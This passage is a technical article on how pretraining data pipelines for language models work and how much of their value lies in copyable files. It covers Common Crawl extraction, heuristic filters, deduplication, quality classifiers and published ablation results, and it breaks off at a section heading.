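# Pretraining data pipelines as know-how that can be stolen

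## What is a pretraining data pipeline, and what could be copied from it?

A pretraining data pipeline is the software, models and settings that turn raw web pages and other sources into the text used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. During pretraining, the model reads trillions of tokens (units of text averaging about three quarters of an English word) and learns to predict each one from those before it. Much of this text comes from the open web, where spam, menus and duplicate pages far outweigh useful text, so a large part of a developer's skill lies in deciding what to discard.

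Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, keep their recipes private. A recipe here means a description of a pipeline's steps and settings, with or without the code. What outsiders know comes largely from four projects. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is a public testbed for data selection, in which every participant can draw on the same pool of 240 trillion tokens and use the same fixed training recipe. *FineWeb* (2024), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, is a web dataset of 15 trillion tokens with a written account of the experiments behind it. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents a family of language models from Ai2, a non-profit research institute that publishes its training data and tools along with its models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the first open-weight model from the company Reflection AI, which was pretrained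 on 23.8 trillion tokens. The report describes the recipe at length, but the company's web parser remains proprietary.

### From an archive file to a training sequence

A web page, such as a physics tutorial with some equations in it, enters most pipelines through Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages, whose periodic snapshots go back to 2008. The August 2026 snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Common Crawl has since added snapshots for September and October, and the October one holds 2.16 billion pages.

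Each snapshot comes in three main file formats. WARC files keep the full HTML of the page and the metadata of the request. In August they took up 84.78 TiB after compression (a tebibyte, or TiB, is about 1.1 terabytes). WET files hold only the text that Common Crawl's software extracts from the HTML, and took up 5.84 TiB. WAT files, according to Skeptric's *Extracing Text, Metadata and Data from Common Crawl*, a guide on a personal blog, are for readers who need only the response metadata, the HTML head or the links. The August WARC data fills 100,000 files, so the tutorial shares a file of a little under a gigabyte with some 21,000 other pages. If the page is very long, its end may be missing, because Common Crawl cut off content at 1 MiB before March 2025 and has cut it off at 5 MiB since then.

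The first stage is text extraction, in which a parser removes menus and markup and keeps the running text. The WET files contain text that has already been extracted, but Hugging Face found too much page boilerplate in them, and Li and colleagues got weaker models when they trained on them, so both extracted text from the WARC files instead. Reflection AI uses its own parser because, it says, open-source ones often corrupt or drop mathematics and code. For a tutorial with equations, extraction may be the most important stage.

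The pipeline then identifies the language of the text, usually with a small classifier. Ai2 keeps only English text, while Reflection AI processes text in other languages in a separate branch, with filters adapted to those languages.

Heuristic filters are hand-written rules that drop documents, such as pages on a blocklist of spam sites, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols or too much internal repetition. Ai2 reports in *Olmo 3* that it began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots and had 38.8 billion left after these rules and the language check. Such rules can wrongly drop a page full of equations. Reflection AI therefore first sorts pages by domain (mathematics, code, other STEM subjects, general English, other languages) and writes separate rules for each.

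Deduplication removes exact copies by matching their hashes, short fingerprints that software computes from each text's content. Near copies need a fuzzier method, usually MinHash, which compares fingerprints of many overlapping word sequences, so two versions of the tutorial that differ only in the footer count as one. Deduplication and a further step that deletes repeated passages cut Ai2's pool from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Developers choose the order of the stages. Reflection AI removes exact copies straight after parsing, which cut 245 billion raw pages to 97 billion before any filter ran.

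A small model called a quality classifier scores each surviving document. It is often trained on grades that a much stronger judge model gave to a sample of pages. Ai2 uses such scores and topic labels to divide its web text into 480 buckets.

Decontamination removes training text that overlaps with the tests developers use to measure the model, because a high score means little if the model was trained on the questions. Reflection AI drops any document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in a test item. This filter would remove the tutorial if it reproduced an exam question that also appears in a benchmark.

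Mixing sets the share of training that each source or quality tier receives, known as its mixture weight. Web text makes up 76% of Ai2's final mix, while Reflection AI gives English web text 35% and code slightly more. The weights also affect how often a page is repeated. Under Ai2's scheme, a web page in the best tier can appear up to seven times, and pages in the worst tiers may not appear at all.

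The last step is packing. The software joins documents end to end with a marker between them, then cuts the result into sequences of fixed length, which for Beam is 16,384 tokens. A tutorial of 1,500 tokens would share its sequence with about ten documents of similar length, and a mask keeps the model from attending across document boundaries. Reflection AI writes out all the sequences in their exact training order before training starts, so the pipeline's output is a single fixed dataset.

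### What the lab holds at the end

Someone with access to a lab's systems would find more than code. The sizes below are orders of magnitude.

| What the lab holds | Size | On file, or in people's heads? |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline code | Small: megabytes | On file |
| Thresholds and blocklists | Small: kilobytes to megabytes | Values on file; the reasons for them often in heads |
| Classifier weights | Small: at most a few gigabytes | On file |
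| Labelled examples and judge prompts | Small: a few gigabytes | On file; the sense of what makes a good prompt partly in heads |
| Mixture weights | Very small: up to a few hundred numbers | On file |
| Records of past ablations (experiments that change one choice at a time) | Small, without the test models themselves | Scores on file; many of the lessons in heads |
| Processed corpus | Large: tens of terabytes | On file |
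| Raw sources | Very large: petabytes | On file, some of it with outside archives and suppliers |

Judging by published figures, everything in the first six rows would arguably fit on a laptop, at roughly a millionth of the volume of the raw sources. An average document in Ai2's cleaned web pool takes up less than 4 kilobytes. At that size, the 450,000 labelled pages on which Hugging Face trained its classifier come to under 2 gigabytes, whereas the FineWeb dataset occupies 44 terabytes. Raw pages are larger. The August snapshot averages about 44 kilobytes of compressed WARC data per page, and at that rate the 245 billion pages behind Beam would fill about 11 petabytes.

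Know-how is not divided between files and people's heads as neatly as it appears in the table. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a program that lists candidate filter rules and ranks them by how much they raise average quality for each share of text they remove. Staff then inspect the documents that each leading rule would remove and keep, and they sometimes adjust a threshold or pick a lower-ranked rule. The code records the rule they chose, but whether it also records why they passed over the top-ranked one depends on the team's habits.

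A copy of a pipeline's code can also leave out what its developers learned from experiments, including failed ones. Hugging Face computed over fifty statistics on better and worse web text, derived seventeen candidate filters from them and kept three. The final code contains those three but doesn't record the fourteen that were rejected. The company also trained 192 models, using over 60,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, to find out which Common Crawl snapshots make better training data. The result is about a hundred scores, which would fit on one page, though the company never found out why some snapshots do worse. Hugging Face published all this, but a frontier lab's equivalent would be in experiment logs and internal memos, and a thief who took only the code repository might well miss it.

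The small items in the table would be the easiest to steal, and Common Crawl is a free substitute for at least part of the raw sources. The central question is therefore whether a thief who ran the copied files on public crawls would get data as good as the lab's. A lab may also hold pages that no public crawl contains. Reflection AI, for example, drew its web text from third-party providers and a selected part of Common Crawl.

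### How to measure data quality

Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited value in picking out good training data. Developers rely instead on ablations, which are training experiments that change one choice and hold the rest fixed. Hugging Face, for instance, trained pairs of identical models with 1.82 billion parameters, one on data that had gone through a given processing step and one on data that had skipped it. It usually trained each model on about 28 billion tokens, then compared the two models' average scores on the same tasks.

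Models of this size take less compute to train than the one a lab means to build, and some evidence suggests they are good enough to stand in for it. When Li and colleagues tested ten curation methods on models of several sizes, scores from 412-million-parameter models correlated at 0.885 with scores from 6.9-billion-parameter models, and scores from 1.4-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.919. Reflection AI is a little more cautious and reports little signal below 500 million active parameters (those the model uses for any one token).

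The simpler of the two usual measures is a benchmark score at fixed compute. The developer keeps the model, the number of training tokens and the training settings the same, changes only the data, and tests the result. The most common benchmark is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. In the trials of Li and colleagues, a model of 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens scored anywhere from 35% to 44% on MMLU depending on details of the filtering model. Small models tend to score at chance level on multiple-choice, mathematics and coding tests, so Ai2 judges its smallest runs by how much probability the model assigns to the correct answer (*Olmo 3*).

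The other measure, compute efficiency, is the compute a baseline would need to reach the same loss, divided by the compute actually used. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, here text held out from training, so lower is better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the calculation. Reflection AI trains the baseline at several sizes and fits a curve that relates its loss $L_{\text{base}}$ to its training compute $C$, which it counts in arithmetic operations:

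$$L_{\text{base}}(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here $a$ is a positive scale factor, $b$ is a negative exponent and $c$ is the loss that the curve approaches but never reaches. Now suppose that a run with a changed pipeline uses compute $C$ and arrives at loss $L$. To find the compute the baseline would have needed for that loss, one solves the curve for it, and division by $C$ then gives the compute efficiency:

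$$\text{CE}(C, L) = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L - c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

As an example with invented numbers, let $a = 2$, $b = -0.5$ and $c = 1$, and let both runs use 100 units of compute. The baseline reaches a loss of $2 \times 100^{-0.5} + 1 = 1.20$, and the run on the new data reaches 1.18. To reach 1.18, the baseline would have needed $((1.18 - 1)/2)^{-2} = 0.09^{-2} \approx 123$ units. The compute efficiency is therefore about 1.23, so a seemingly negligible difference of 0.02 in loss is equivalent to about 23% more compute.

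Reflection AI treats changes of less than 5% in either direction as noise. It also requires a gain to hold up across model sizes without harming stability or later test results. The final Beam run went through its 13.7 trillion unique tokens 1.73 times on average. A small test run drawing on the same pool would hardly ever repeat a document, so its results would not show a shortage of good text. Reflection AI therefore shrinks the pool for each test run in proportion to the run's length.

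Compute efficiency also depends on the held-out text. The company fits a separate curve for each validation set, and those sets are in-house, so an outsider cannot reproduce its exact figures. Still, the measure has a clear advantage over a benchmark for judging a theft because it converts a gap in data quality into an amount of extra compute. With the lab's own corpus as the baseline, a thief whose rebuilt corpus scored 0.8 would need 25% more compute than the lab to reach the same loss. If the rebuilt corpus scored 0.97, the lab's own researchers could not tell the two apart.

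## How much do filtering choices change the model that results?

How much a thief would lose by getting the filters wrong depends on how much filtering can change a model. The first large public measurements of this effect date from 2024, when two teams trained hundreds of models on differently processed versions of the same web text.

### The 2024 experiments

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) formally reports Hugging Face's ablations. The test models have 1.71 billion parameters, slightly fewer than in the company's earlier write-up. For each version of the data, the team trained two models with different random samples of the text and different starting weights, then averaged their scores, because a single run can score high or low by chance. The usual runs used 28 billion tokens, but the team also did runs of 350 billion to check that the gains added up from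 one step to the next. The team trained over 70 models, using about 80,000 hours of H100 chip time.

The eight benchmarks are MMLU, two sets of school science questions and five tests of common sense, such as HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. The team chose tests on which models of this size beat chance, improve steadily during training and vary little between runs. These criteria make the scores fairly dependable but exclude coding and long calculations.

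Both 2024 teams rejected Common Crawl's ready-made WET text and measured how using it affects the resulting model. From a single 2019 snapshot, Hugging Face got about 254 billion tokens out of the WET files and about 200 billion by running Trafilatura, an open-source parser, on the original HTML. The smaller set produced a much better model. Hugging Face published the difference only as curves, but Li and colleagues give scores on CORE, an average over 22 tasks, rescaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect result. With models of 1.4 billion parameters, WET text scored 20.7, text from Trafilatura 24.5 and text from another open-source parser, Resiliparse, 24.1. The choice of parser therefore made little difference, but both parsers beat WET text by more than three points. Resiliparse runs eight times as fast as Trafilatura, so Li's team used it for the whole pool.

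Penedo and colleagues then added heuristic filters in layers. The base layer was a blocklist of adult sites, a language check, and the quality and repetition rules that DeepMind had published with its Gopher model in 2021. It left about 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots, and training on text filtered this way produced a clearly better model than training on unfiltered text.

The next filters came from C4, a dataset that Google built from one 2019 snapshot. C4 was far smaller than FineWeb, yet models trained on it did better on HellaSwag, so the FineWeb team applied C4's rules to the same snapshot to find out why. The rule that drops every line without closing punctuation gave the largest single gain, but it removed around 30% of tokens. Rules on curly brackets and word lengths gave small gains and removed 2.8% and 4.3% of tokens, respectively. All the rules except the punctuation rule,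 applied together, did better than the punctuation rule alone and removed only about 7% of tokens. The team adopted that combination.

The last layer came from the team's own candidate rules, each of which it tested on the 2019 snapshot. (The paper counts sixteen of them, one fewer than the earlier write-up.) Some of the results, as averages over the eight benchmarks:

| Drop a page if ... | Tokens removed | Average score |
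|---|---|---|
| under 12% of its lines end in punctuation | 10.1% | 42.85% |
| at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines | 12.5% | 42.78% |
| at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters | 3.7% | 42.65% |
| its commonest two- to four-word phrases fill too much of it | 56.7% | 42.58% |
| its lines average under five words | 0.8% | 42.39% |
| its lines average under 56 characters | 6.5% | 42.12% |

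All sixteen scores lie between 42.0% and 42.9%, and differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise. The amount of text removed varies far more. The rule on common phrases removes more than half the corpus and does no better than the rule on short lines, which removes under 4%. The team kept the rules on punctuation, repeated lines and short lines, which together removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

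Li and colleagues built DataComp-LM so that different teams could compare such choices on equal terms. Its pool contains 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion documents, all the pages that Common Crawl gathered before 2023, and takes up 370 terabytes compressed. Participants choose one of five scales, which range from training a 412-million-parameter model on 8.2 billion tokens (26 H100 hours) to training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens (7,300 H100 hours). They may filter the pool or mix in their own data, and the resulting model is scored on a suite of 53 tasks.

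The team ran 416 baseline experiments on this testbed. It first compared four existing public datasets by training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens from each. C4 had the lowest CORE score, 34.2, and RefinedWeb, which is filtered from Common Crawl alone, had the highest, 36.9. RedPajama and Dolma, which add sources such as Wikipedia to their web text, scored in between, so careful web filtering raised the score more than adding reputable sources did. In a separate test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, adding the best quality classifier to RefinedWeb's heuristic rules raised CORE from 27.5 to 30.2.

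The team used the best settings to build a dataset called DCLM-Baseline. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this dataset, scored 63.7% on MMLU. The best earlier model with public training data, MAP-Neo, had reached 57.1% after 4.5 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose data is private, reached 66.2% after 15 trillion.

The comparison with MAP-Neo doesn't isolate filtering, because MAP-Neo had a different training set-up and the final run also used public collections of code and mathematics. Mathematics made up 30% of the text in that run's closing phase. Two runs with identical models give a cleaner measure. After about 280 billion tokens, the model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8% on MMLU, while the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that a classifier picked for educational value, scored 37.3%. That gap of more than 13 points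 is large for two carefully built public datasets, but it shrinks to seven points on CORE, which covers many more kinds of task.

### Standard rules and technical text

By 2026 several teams had begun studying what the usual filtering rules discard. In *FLUX* (March 2026), Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues compare the pipeline of their company, BluBridge, with those of FineWeb and DataComp-LM. They first ran parsers on 10,000 WARC files from a December 2025 snapshot. Trafilatura kept 35.5 billion English tokens and Resiliparse kept 54.6 billion. Models with 530 million parameters, each trained on 10.6 billion tokens, averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks when trained on Trafilatura's text and 40.9% on Resiliparse's. Trafilatura took 47 hours to process the files, while Resiliparse took under seven. BluBridge chose its own parser, Apex, which is faster still, keeps about as much text as Resiliparse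 and led to a score of 41.2%. In DataComp-LM's test, which applied RefinedWeb's heuristic rules after each parser, Trafilatura's lead over Resiliparse was only 0.4 points, so later filters probably compensate for much of what a looser parser lets through.

The FLUX team then varied the heuristic rules and trained another 530-million-parameter model on each resulting dataset. The token counts are for the same snapshot after deduplication.

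| Rules | Tokens kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Site blocklist and language check only | 42.4 billion | 41.76% |
| Plus the standard rules, which drop whole pages | 23.4 billion | 44.24% |
| Plus removal of poor lines within pages | 21.0 billion | 44.68% |
| FLUX's final rules | 27.2 billion | 45.45% |
| DataComp-LM's rules | 24.8 billion | 44.40% |
| FineWeb's rules | 24.5 billion | 44.31% |

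FLUX's final rules keep more text than the older ones because they delete bad lines instead of whole pages. They also omit C4's banned-word list, which discards any page containing a listed word. The three published pipelines differ by about one point, whereas a developer who used almost no rules would fall 2.6 to 3.7 points behind them. Most of the benefit of heuristic filtering therefore comes from using any sensible set of rules.

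After adding classifiers, the team trained models of 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens. FLUX averaged 51.9% on nine benchmarks, compared with 50.5% for DataComp-LM's pipeline and 48.8% for FineWeb. FLUX reached DataComp-LM's final score after 39 billion tokens, using 34% less compute. Part of this lead is suspect because one of FLUX's two classifiers learned to favour pages that resemble the practice questions of those same nine benchmarks. In a test without the classifiers, at one billion parameters, FLUX led FineWeb by only half a point. On MMLU, the full pipeline scored 32.1%, practically the same as DataComp-LM's 32.0%.

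*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), published in July by the Chinese internet company Meituan, measures the losses more directly. Removing exact copies and blocklisted sites left 39.1 billion documents. The usual rules at their original thresholds would have kept 12.7 billion (32.6%). The team dropped five rules, loosened three and kept 34.2 billion (87.3%). One of the loosened rules discards pages with too few letters. It was meant to catch garbled text, but at its original threshold of 80% it also caught pages full of formulas, so Meituan lowered the threshold to 26%. Pages on mathematics, science and code now skip the rules altogether.

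Looser rules let in more junk, so a small model scores every page on nine aspects of quality and assigns it a topic. Meituan trained this model on 500,000 pages that OpenAI's GPT-4o had graded. Removing pages that score badly on writing, coherence, completeness or safety leaves 23.2 billion documents, and deduplication cuts these to 6.4 billion.

CuraWeb's main departure from earlier pipelines is the final selection, which weighs quality and diversity together. Each remaining page $i$ gets a weight

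$$s_i = 0.6\,q_i + 0.4\,d_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the sum of the page's scores for knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning, and $d_i$ measures how unusual the page is. The software groups all pages into about 49,000 clusters by meaning and assigns a higher $d_i$ to pages in loose clusters that are far from the others. Pages with higher weights are more likely to enter the final corpus of 2 trillion tokens. A dense cluster of near-identical recipe pages, for instance, would contribute fewer pages than it would if the weights depended only on quality.

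To test CuraWeb, Meituan trained 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens from it and from each of four public datasets. The CuraWeb model averaged 48.07% over ten benchmarks, compared with 46.25% for the DCLM-Baseline model and 44.26% for the FineWeb-Edu model, which came last. About 65% of CuraWeb's margin over DCLM-Baseline came from two related benchmarks: MMLU, where it scored 47.2% against 39.2%, and the harder MMLU-Pro, where it scored 14.9% against 11.1%. Over the other eight, its lead averaged 0.8 points, and it trailed on three of them. When the models were trained on one trillion tokens, CuraWeb's overall lead over DCLM-Baseline was 1.95 points.

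Meituan also tested its filtering stage separately. The full two-stage filter gave about the same benchmark scores as filtering by rules alone but kept about twice as much good text. This suggests that the looser rules mainly add volume, which matters little in a short test run but a great deal in a long one.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that Reflection AI tested a standard set of filtering rules on the web text about mathematics, code and other STEM subjects that had made it into Beam's final mixture. The company used the MassiveWeb rules, the family that DeepMind wrote for Gopher, at their published thresholds. They would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each subject, about 1.8 trillion in all, or 13% of the unique tokens in the mixture.

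Heuristic rules measure only surface features of a page, so a threshold that separates ordinary prose from junk will also discard many technical pages. Formulas lower the share of letters, code consists largely of short lines without full stops, and tables are repetitive. One of C4's rules drops any document that contains a curly bracket, which most programs in languages such as C or Java need. FineWeb adopted that rule, and Penedo and colleagues warn users that code is probably scarce in the dataset.

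To avoid such losses, Reflection AI sorts its web text by subject before any heuristic rule runs. Three small classifiers score each document for mathematics, code and other STEM content. To sharpen them, the company repeatedly retrained them on documents where they disagreed with a judge model. A document goes first to mathematics if its score there is high enough, otherwise to code, and otherwise to STEM. A language identifier divides the rest into English and non-English text. Each subject then has its own deduplication, its own rules and, except for mathematics, its own quality classifier. The token counts, in trillions and without the non-English branch, run as follows:

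| Subject | After the split | After deduplication | After heuristic rules | After quality classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Other STEM | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| General English | 100.82 | 46.96 | 14.87 | 6.69 |
| Total | 111.01 | 52.67 | 19.50 | 9.74 |

The heuristic rules removed 68% of the general English text but only 15% of the STEM text and 18% of the code. As a result, technical subjects grew from 9% of the tokens at the start to 31% at the end. The last column holds about 3 trillion technical tokens, more than the 80-to-88% test implies, so the final mixture probably used only part of them.

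The test has two weaknesses. Reflection AI had already selected this text by its own quality standards, so a high removal rate partly measures how much those standards differ from DeepMind's. The test also counts tokens without comparing models trained with and without them. Still, Meituan found the same fault in the same family of rules using a different method. Beam's training run also went through its code and STEM text more than twice on average, so losing 1.8 trillion unique tokens would have meant even more repetition.

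### Benchmarks, baselines and scale

Large gains on MMLU need the most caution, because MMLU is an exam, and a filter that favours textbook-like pages can raise exam scores faster than it raises general ability. Tests by Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face suggest this happens. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, against 33% and 46% for a model trained on plain FineWeb. They also measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on scientific papers (10.2 against 12.2) but worse on a general sample of Common Crawl (18.3 against 14.5) and on Reddit posts (29.9 against 23.8). A stricter cut-off for educational value raised scores on knowledge and reasoning further, but according to Hugging Face it significantly lowered scores on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical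 sense.

Copied exam questions don't seem to explain the gains, at least for DataComp-LM. When its developers removed passages that matched MMLU questions and retrained the model, it scored 52.7% on MMLU, against 51.8% before. But DataComp-LM's classifier may well favour pages that read like answers to questions, because its examples of good text were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. A search for matching text can't detect that similarity in style.

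Scores for the same dataset also differ between teams. On FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues' 1.71-billion-parameter model reached 37% on MMLU after 350 billion tokens, while Meituan's 3-billion-parameter model reached 28% after 200 billion. The shorter run may explain part of the gap, but a larger model should not fall nine points behind, so the two teams probably pose or score the questions differently. Scores are therefore comparable only within one team's set-up, and that team usually has a stake in the outcome. BluBridge and Meituan each tested their own pipeline against baselines they had trained themselves, and neither compared its result with the other's.

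Scores also vary randomly between training runs. DataComp-LM reports 50.8% in one place and 51.8% in another for what appears to be the same dataset at the same scale, and says that this variation could not be explored sufficiently. A one-point difference on MMLU between two single runs therefore means little, but the 13-point gap between DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu is far too large to be random variation of this kind.

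Frontier labs train much larger models, for much longer, than those in the comparisons above. The longest of those comparisons with a fixed model size and matched token budgets is Meituan's, at one trillion tokens. Beam's run used 23.8 trillion, and Beam, with 23.4 billion active parameters, is probably smaller than the largest frontier models. Some evidence suggests that the ranking of datasets holds at larger scales. In DataComp-LM, results from small models were good predictors of results from larger ones, CuraWeb kept its lead when training was five times longer, and Reflection AI reports that its recipe behaved predictably over four orders of magnitude in compute. None of this establishes how large the gain from better filters would be at frontier scale.

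The best filter also depends on the length of training. In a short run, a developer can keep only the best pages, because the run ends before using them all. DCLM-Baseline keeps the top 10% of documents by classifier score. According to its developers, removing exact copies shrinks its 3.8 trillion tokens to about 2 trillion, removing near copies shrinks them to about 1 trillion, and a run as long as Beam's would go through that 1 trillion about 24 times. They list this strict filtering as a possible limitation of their approach.

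The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection AI divided its English web text into twenty quality tiers of equal size and trained models of increasing size on the top few. The top three tiers gave the best result at the smallest scale, and the top six did at the largest scales. Because the final run would be much longer than any of these tests, the company kept nine tiers, or 45% of the text. Public ablations at a few billion tokens would have pointed to a much stricter filter.

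A lab's files would record such settings, and a thief would get them without paying for the experiments. But a setting of nine suits a training run about as long as Beam's. By Reflection AI's measurements, a thief with a tenth of the lab's compute should filter more strictly than the lab did, and would need at least a few ablations to find out how much more strictly.

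## Is the quality classifier the part most worth stealing?

Reflection AI's setting of nine quality tiers is useless without the classifier that sorts pages into them. Li and colleagues call filtering with such models a key component of an effective pipeline. If stealing one small file could give a thief a large part of a lab's data quality, that file would probably be the classifier.

### How developers make a quality classifier

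A judge model is too slow to run on a whole crawl, so developers have it grade a sample and then train a small classifier on the grades. Hugging Face published every step of this procedure for FineWeb-Edu.

The team took a random sample of 460,000 pages from one Common Crawl snapshot of early 2024 and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, grade each page for educational value from 0 to 5. The prompt is about 300 words long and describes an additive scale. A page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, and a second if it touches on school subjects in a superficial or disorganised way. It earns a third for a coherent introduction to key concepts from a school curriculum, a fourth for something close to a textbook chapter, and a fifth for outstanding teaching material with detailed reasoning and nothing too complex for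 a school pupil. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words before giving the score. Penedo and colleagues tried several prompt formats and found that this additive one worked best, because the model can check one criterion at a time.

The team limited the scale to school level to stop the judge from favouring highly technical pages such as scientific abstracts, so a rigorous university text cannot get the top score. As a result, the finished dataset has more pages on education, history and politics than FineWeb and fewer on business, law, entertainment and travel.

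Hugging Face then built the small model from an existing embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained only a linear layer on top of it to predict the grade. It used 410,000 of the graded pages for training and kept 50,000 for checking. With a cutoff of 3, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82% on the pages it had not seen. (F1 combines the share of selected pages that deserved selection with the share of deserving pages that the classifier found.) Because the team treated Llama's grades as the truth, the 82% measures how well the small model imitates Llama, not whether Llama's grades were right.

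Scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb then took 6,000 H100 hours. The judge has over 600 times as many parameters as the embedding model, so if compute time grew in proportion to parameter count, scoring the same tokens with the judge would have taken nearly 4 million hours.

The team chose the cutoff last, by training models on 28 billion tokens selected at different cutoffs. A cutoff of 3 gave the best average score and left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than 9% of FineWeb. The filter also saved a good deal of training. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, whereas one trained on Matrix, the next best public dataset on that test, needed about 300 billion to reach a similar score. Hugging Face has released the prompt, the labels and the classifier, so nobody needs to steal them.

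### Why fastText is cheap

Many teams use an even simpler classifier. fastText, open-source software from Facebook's researchers, treats a document as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. It stores a short list of numbers, called a vector, for each word and each pair. To score a document, the software averages the vectors of everything in it and applies a linear function to the result. With two classes, good and bad, the calculation amounts to

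$$p = \sigma\!\left(w \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i + b\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th word or pair, $N$ is the number of words and pairs in the document, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers that the software learns along with the vectors. The function $\sigma$ converts the result into the probability $p$ that the document is good. Word pairs help because single words can mislead. For example, "cart" appears in good prose, but "to cart" appears mostly on shopping pages.

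fastText needs one table lookup and one addition for each word or pair, so it can score trillions of tokens without graphics chips. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi point out in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* that it runs on ordinary processors and that the work is easy to spread over many cores. In exchange for this speed, fastText ignores word order beyond neighbouring pairs, so it can detect the vocabulary of a good explanation but not whether the explanation makes sense.

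### DataComp-LM's comparison of filters

DataComp-LM compared this simple method with more elaborate ones. Li and colleagues started from web text that had passed RefinedWeb's heuristic rules, applied one additional filter in each run, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the remaining text.

| Additional filter | CORE score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Keep the pages with the most important incoming links (PageRank, top 20%) | 26.1 |
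| Remove pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Linear classifier on text embeddings | 27.2 |
| Ask a language model whether each page is useful | 28.6 |
| Keep text that a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| Keep text on which a small language model is confident | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

Three of the seven filters did worse than no filter. fastText beat the far more expensive method of running every page through a language model.

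Li's team trained this classifier on about 400,000 documents, half good examples and half bad, without having a judge model grade pages. The bad examples were random pages from RefinedWeb. The good ones were the instructions and Reddit posts mentioned earlier, which came from two public sources, OpenHermes 2.5 and the forum Explain Like I'm Five. The team also tried other good examples, this time with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens.

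| Good examples | Share of documents kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Same | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| Same | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
| Wikipedia, books and web pages shared on Reddit | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Web pages shared on Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |

RefinedWeb, with no classifier, scored 36.9 on CORE at this scale. A classifier that selected pages resembling Wikipedia therefore seems to have produced worse training data than the heuristic rules alone, although most readers would rate Wikipedia above a Reddit forum. This fits the team's finding that human judgements of quality helped little.

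Such details of the filter account for the range of 35% to 44% on MMLU mentioned earlier. Doubling the training run from about 140 to 280 billion tokens raised the score of a model trained on the finished dataset from 38.3% to 50.8%, so choosing the right filter gave a good part of the gain from doubling compute. A frontier lab's files may hold the result of a similar search, but anyone can already use the best filter from this one.

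### Larger classifiers

fastText won Li's comparison, but the only larger classifier in it was a linear layer on fixed embeddings. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, tested a larger model that it had retrained in full. According to *Fasttext vs BERT*, the team trained fastText and BERT on the same data, with MMLU questions as good examples and documents from the DataComp-LM pool as bad ones. BERT is a language model from Google that reads each word in the context of the words around it. Each classifier then scored FineWeb pages, and the team trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the top 10% and the top 20%.

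Training on the 20% of the pool that BERT scored highest gave the best results overall. On Paloma, a set of held-out texts from many kinds of source, loss was about 0.015 bits per byte lower with BERT than with fastText. The team considers this gap significant, though each setting appears to rest on a single run. Without a fitted loss curve, the gap can't be converted into an amount of compute. The team suspects that the top 10% would have done best if the original pool had been larger.

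It concluded that a developer with enough compute to run BERT over Common Crawl has no real reason to use fastText. Beam's figures support this. After the heuristic rules, Beam's general English web text came to 14.9 trillion tokens, almost exactly the size of FineWeb. At Hugging Face's rate, an embedding-based classifier would take about 6,000 H100 hours to score it. Beam's pretraining used 6,144 newer chips for just under four weeks, or about 4 million chip-hours, so scoring would add less than 0.2%.

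Marin also compared sources of good examples, using 42 billion tokens from a 2024 snapshot of FineWeb and keeping the top 20%. *Quality Classifier Comparison* reports that the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange gave the lowest loss on held-out text, with Wikipedia close behind. Wikipedia had done badly in Li's test. The two teams used different cutoffs and model sizes, but the difference in measure probably matters more. Li's test used CORE, a set of tasks with right answers, while Marin measured how well the model predicts text. A lab's classifier therefore suits the goals its developers measured, and it might be less useful to a thief with other goals.

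### Reflection AI's classifier for Beam

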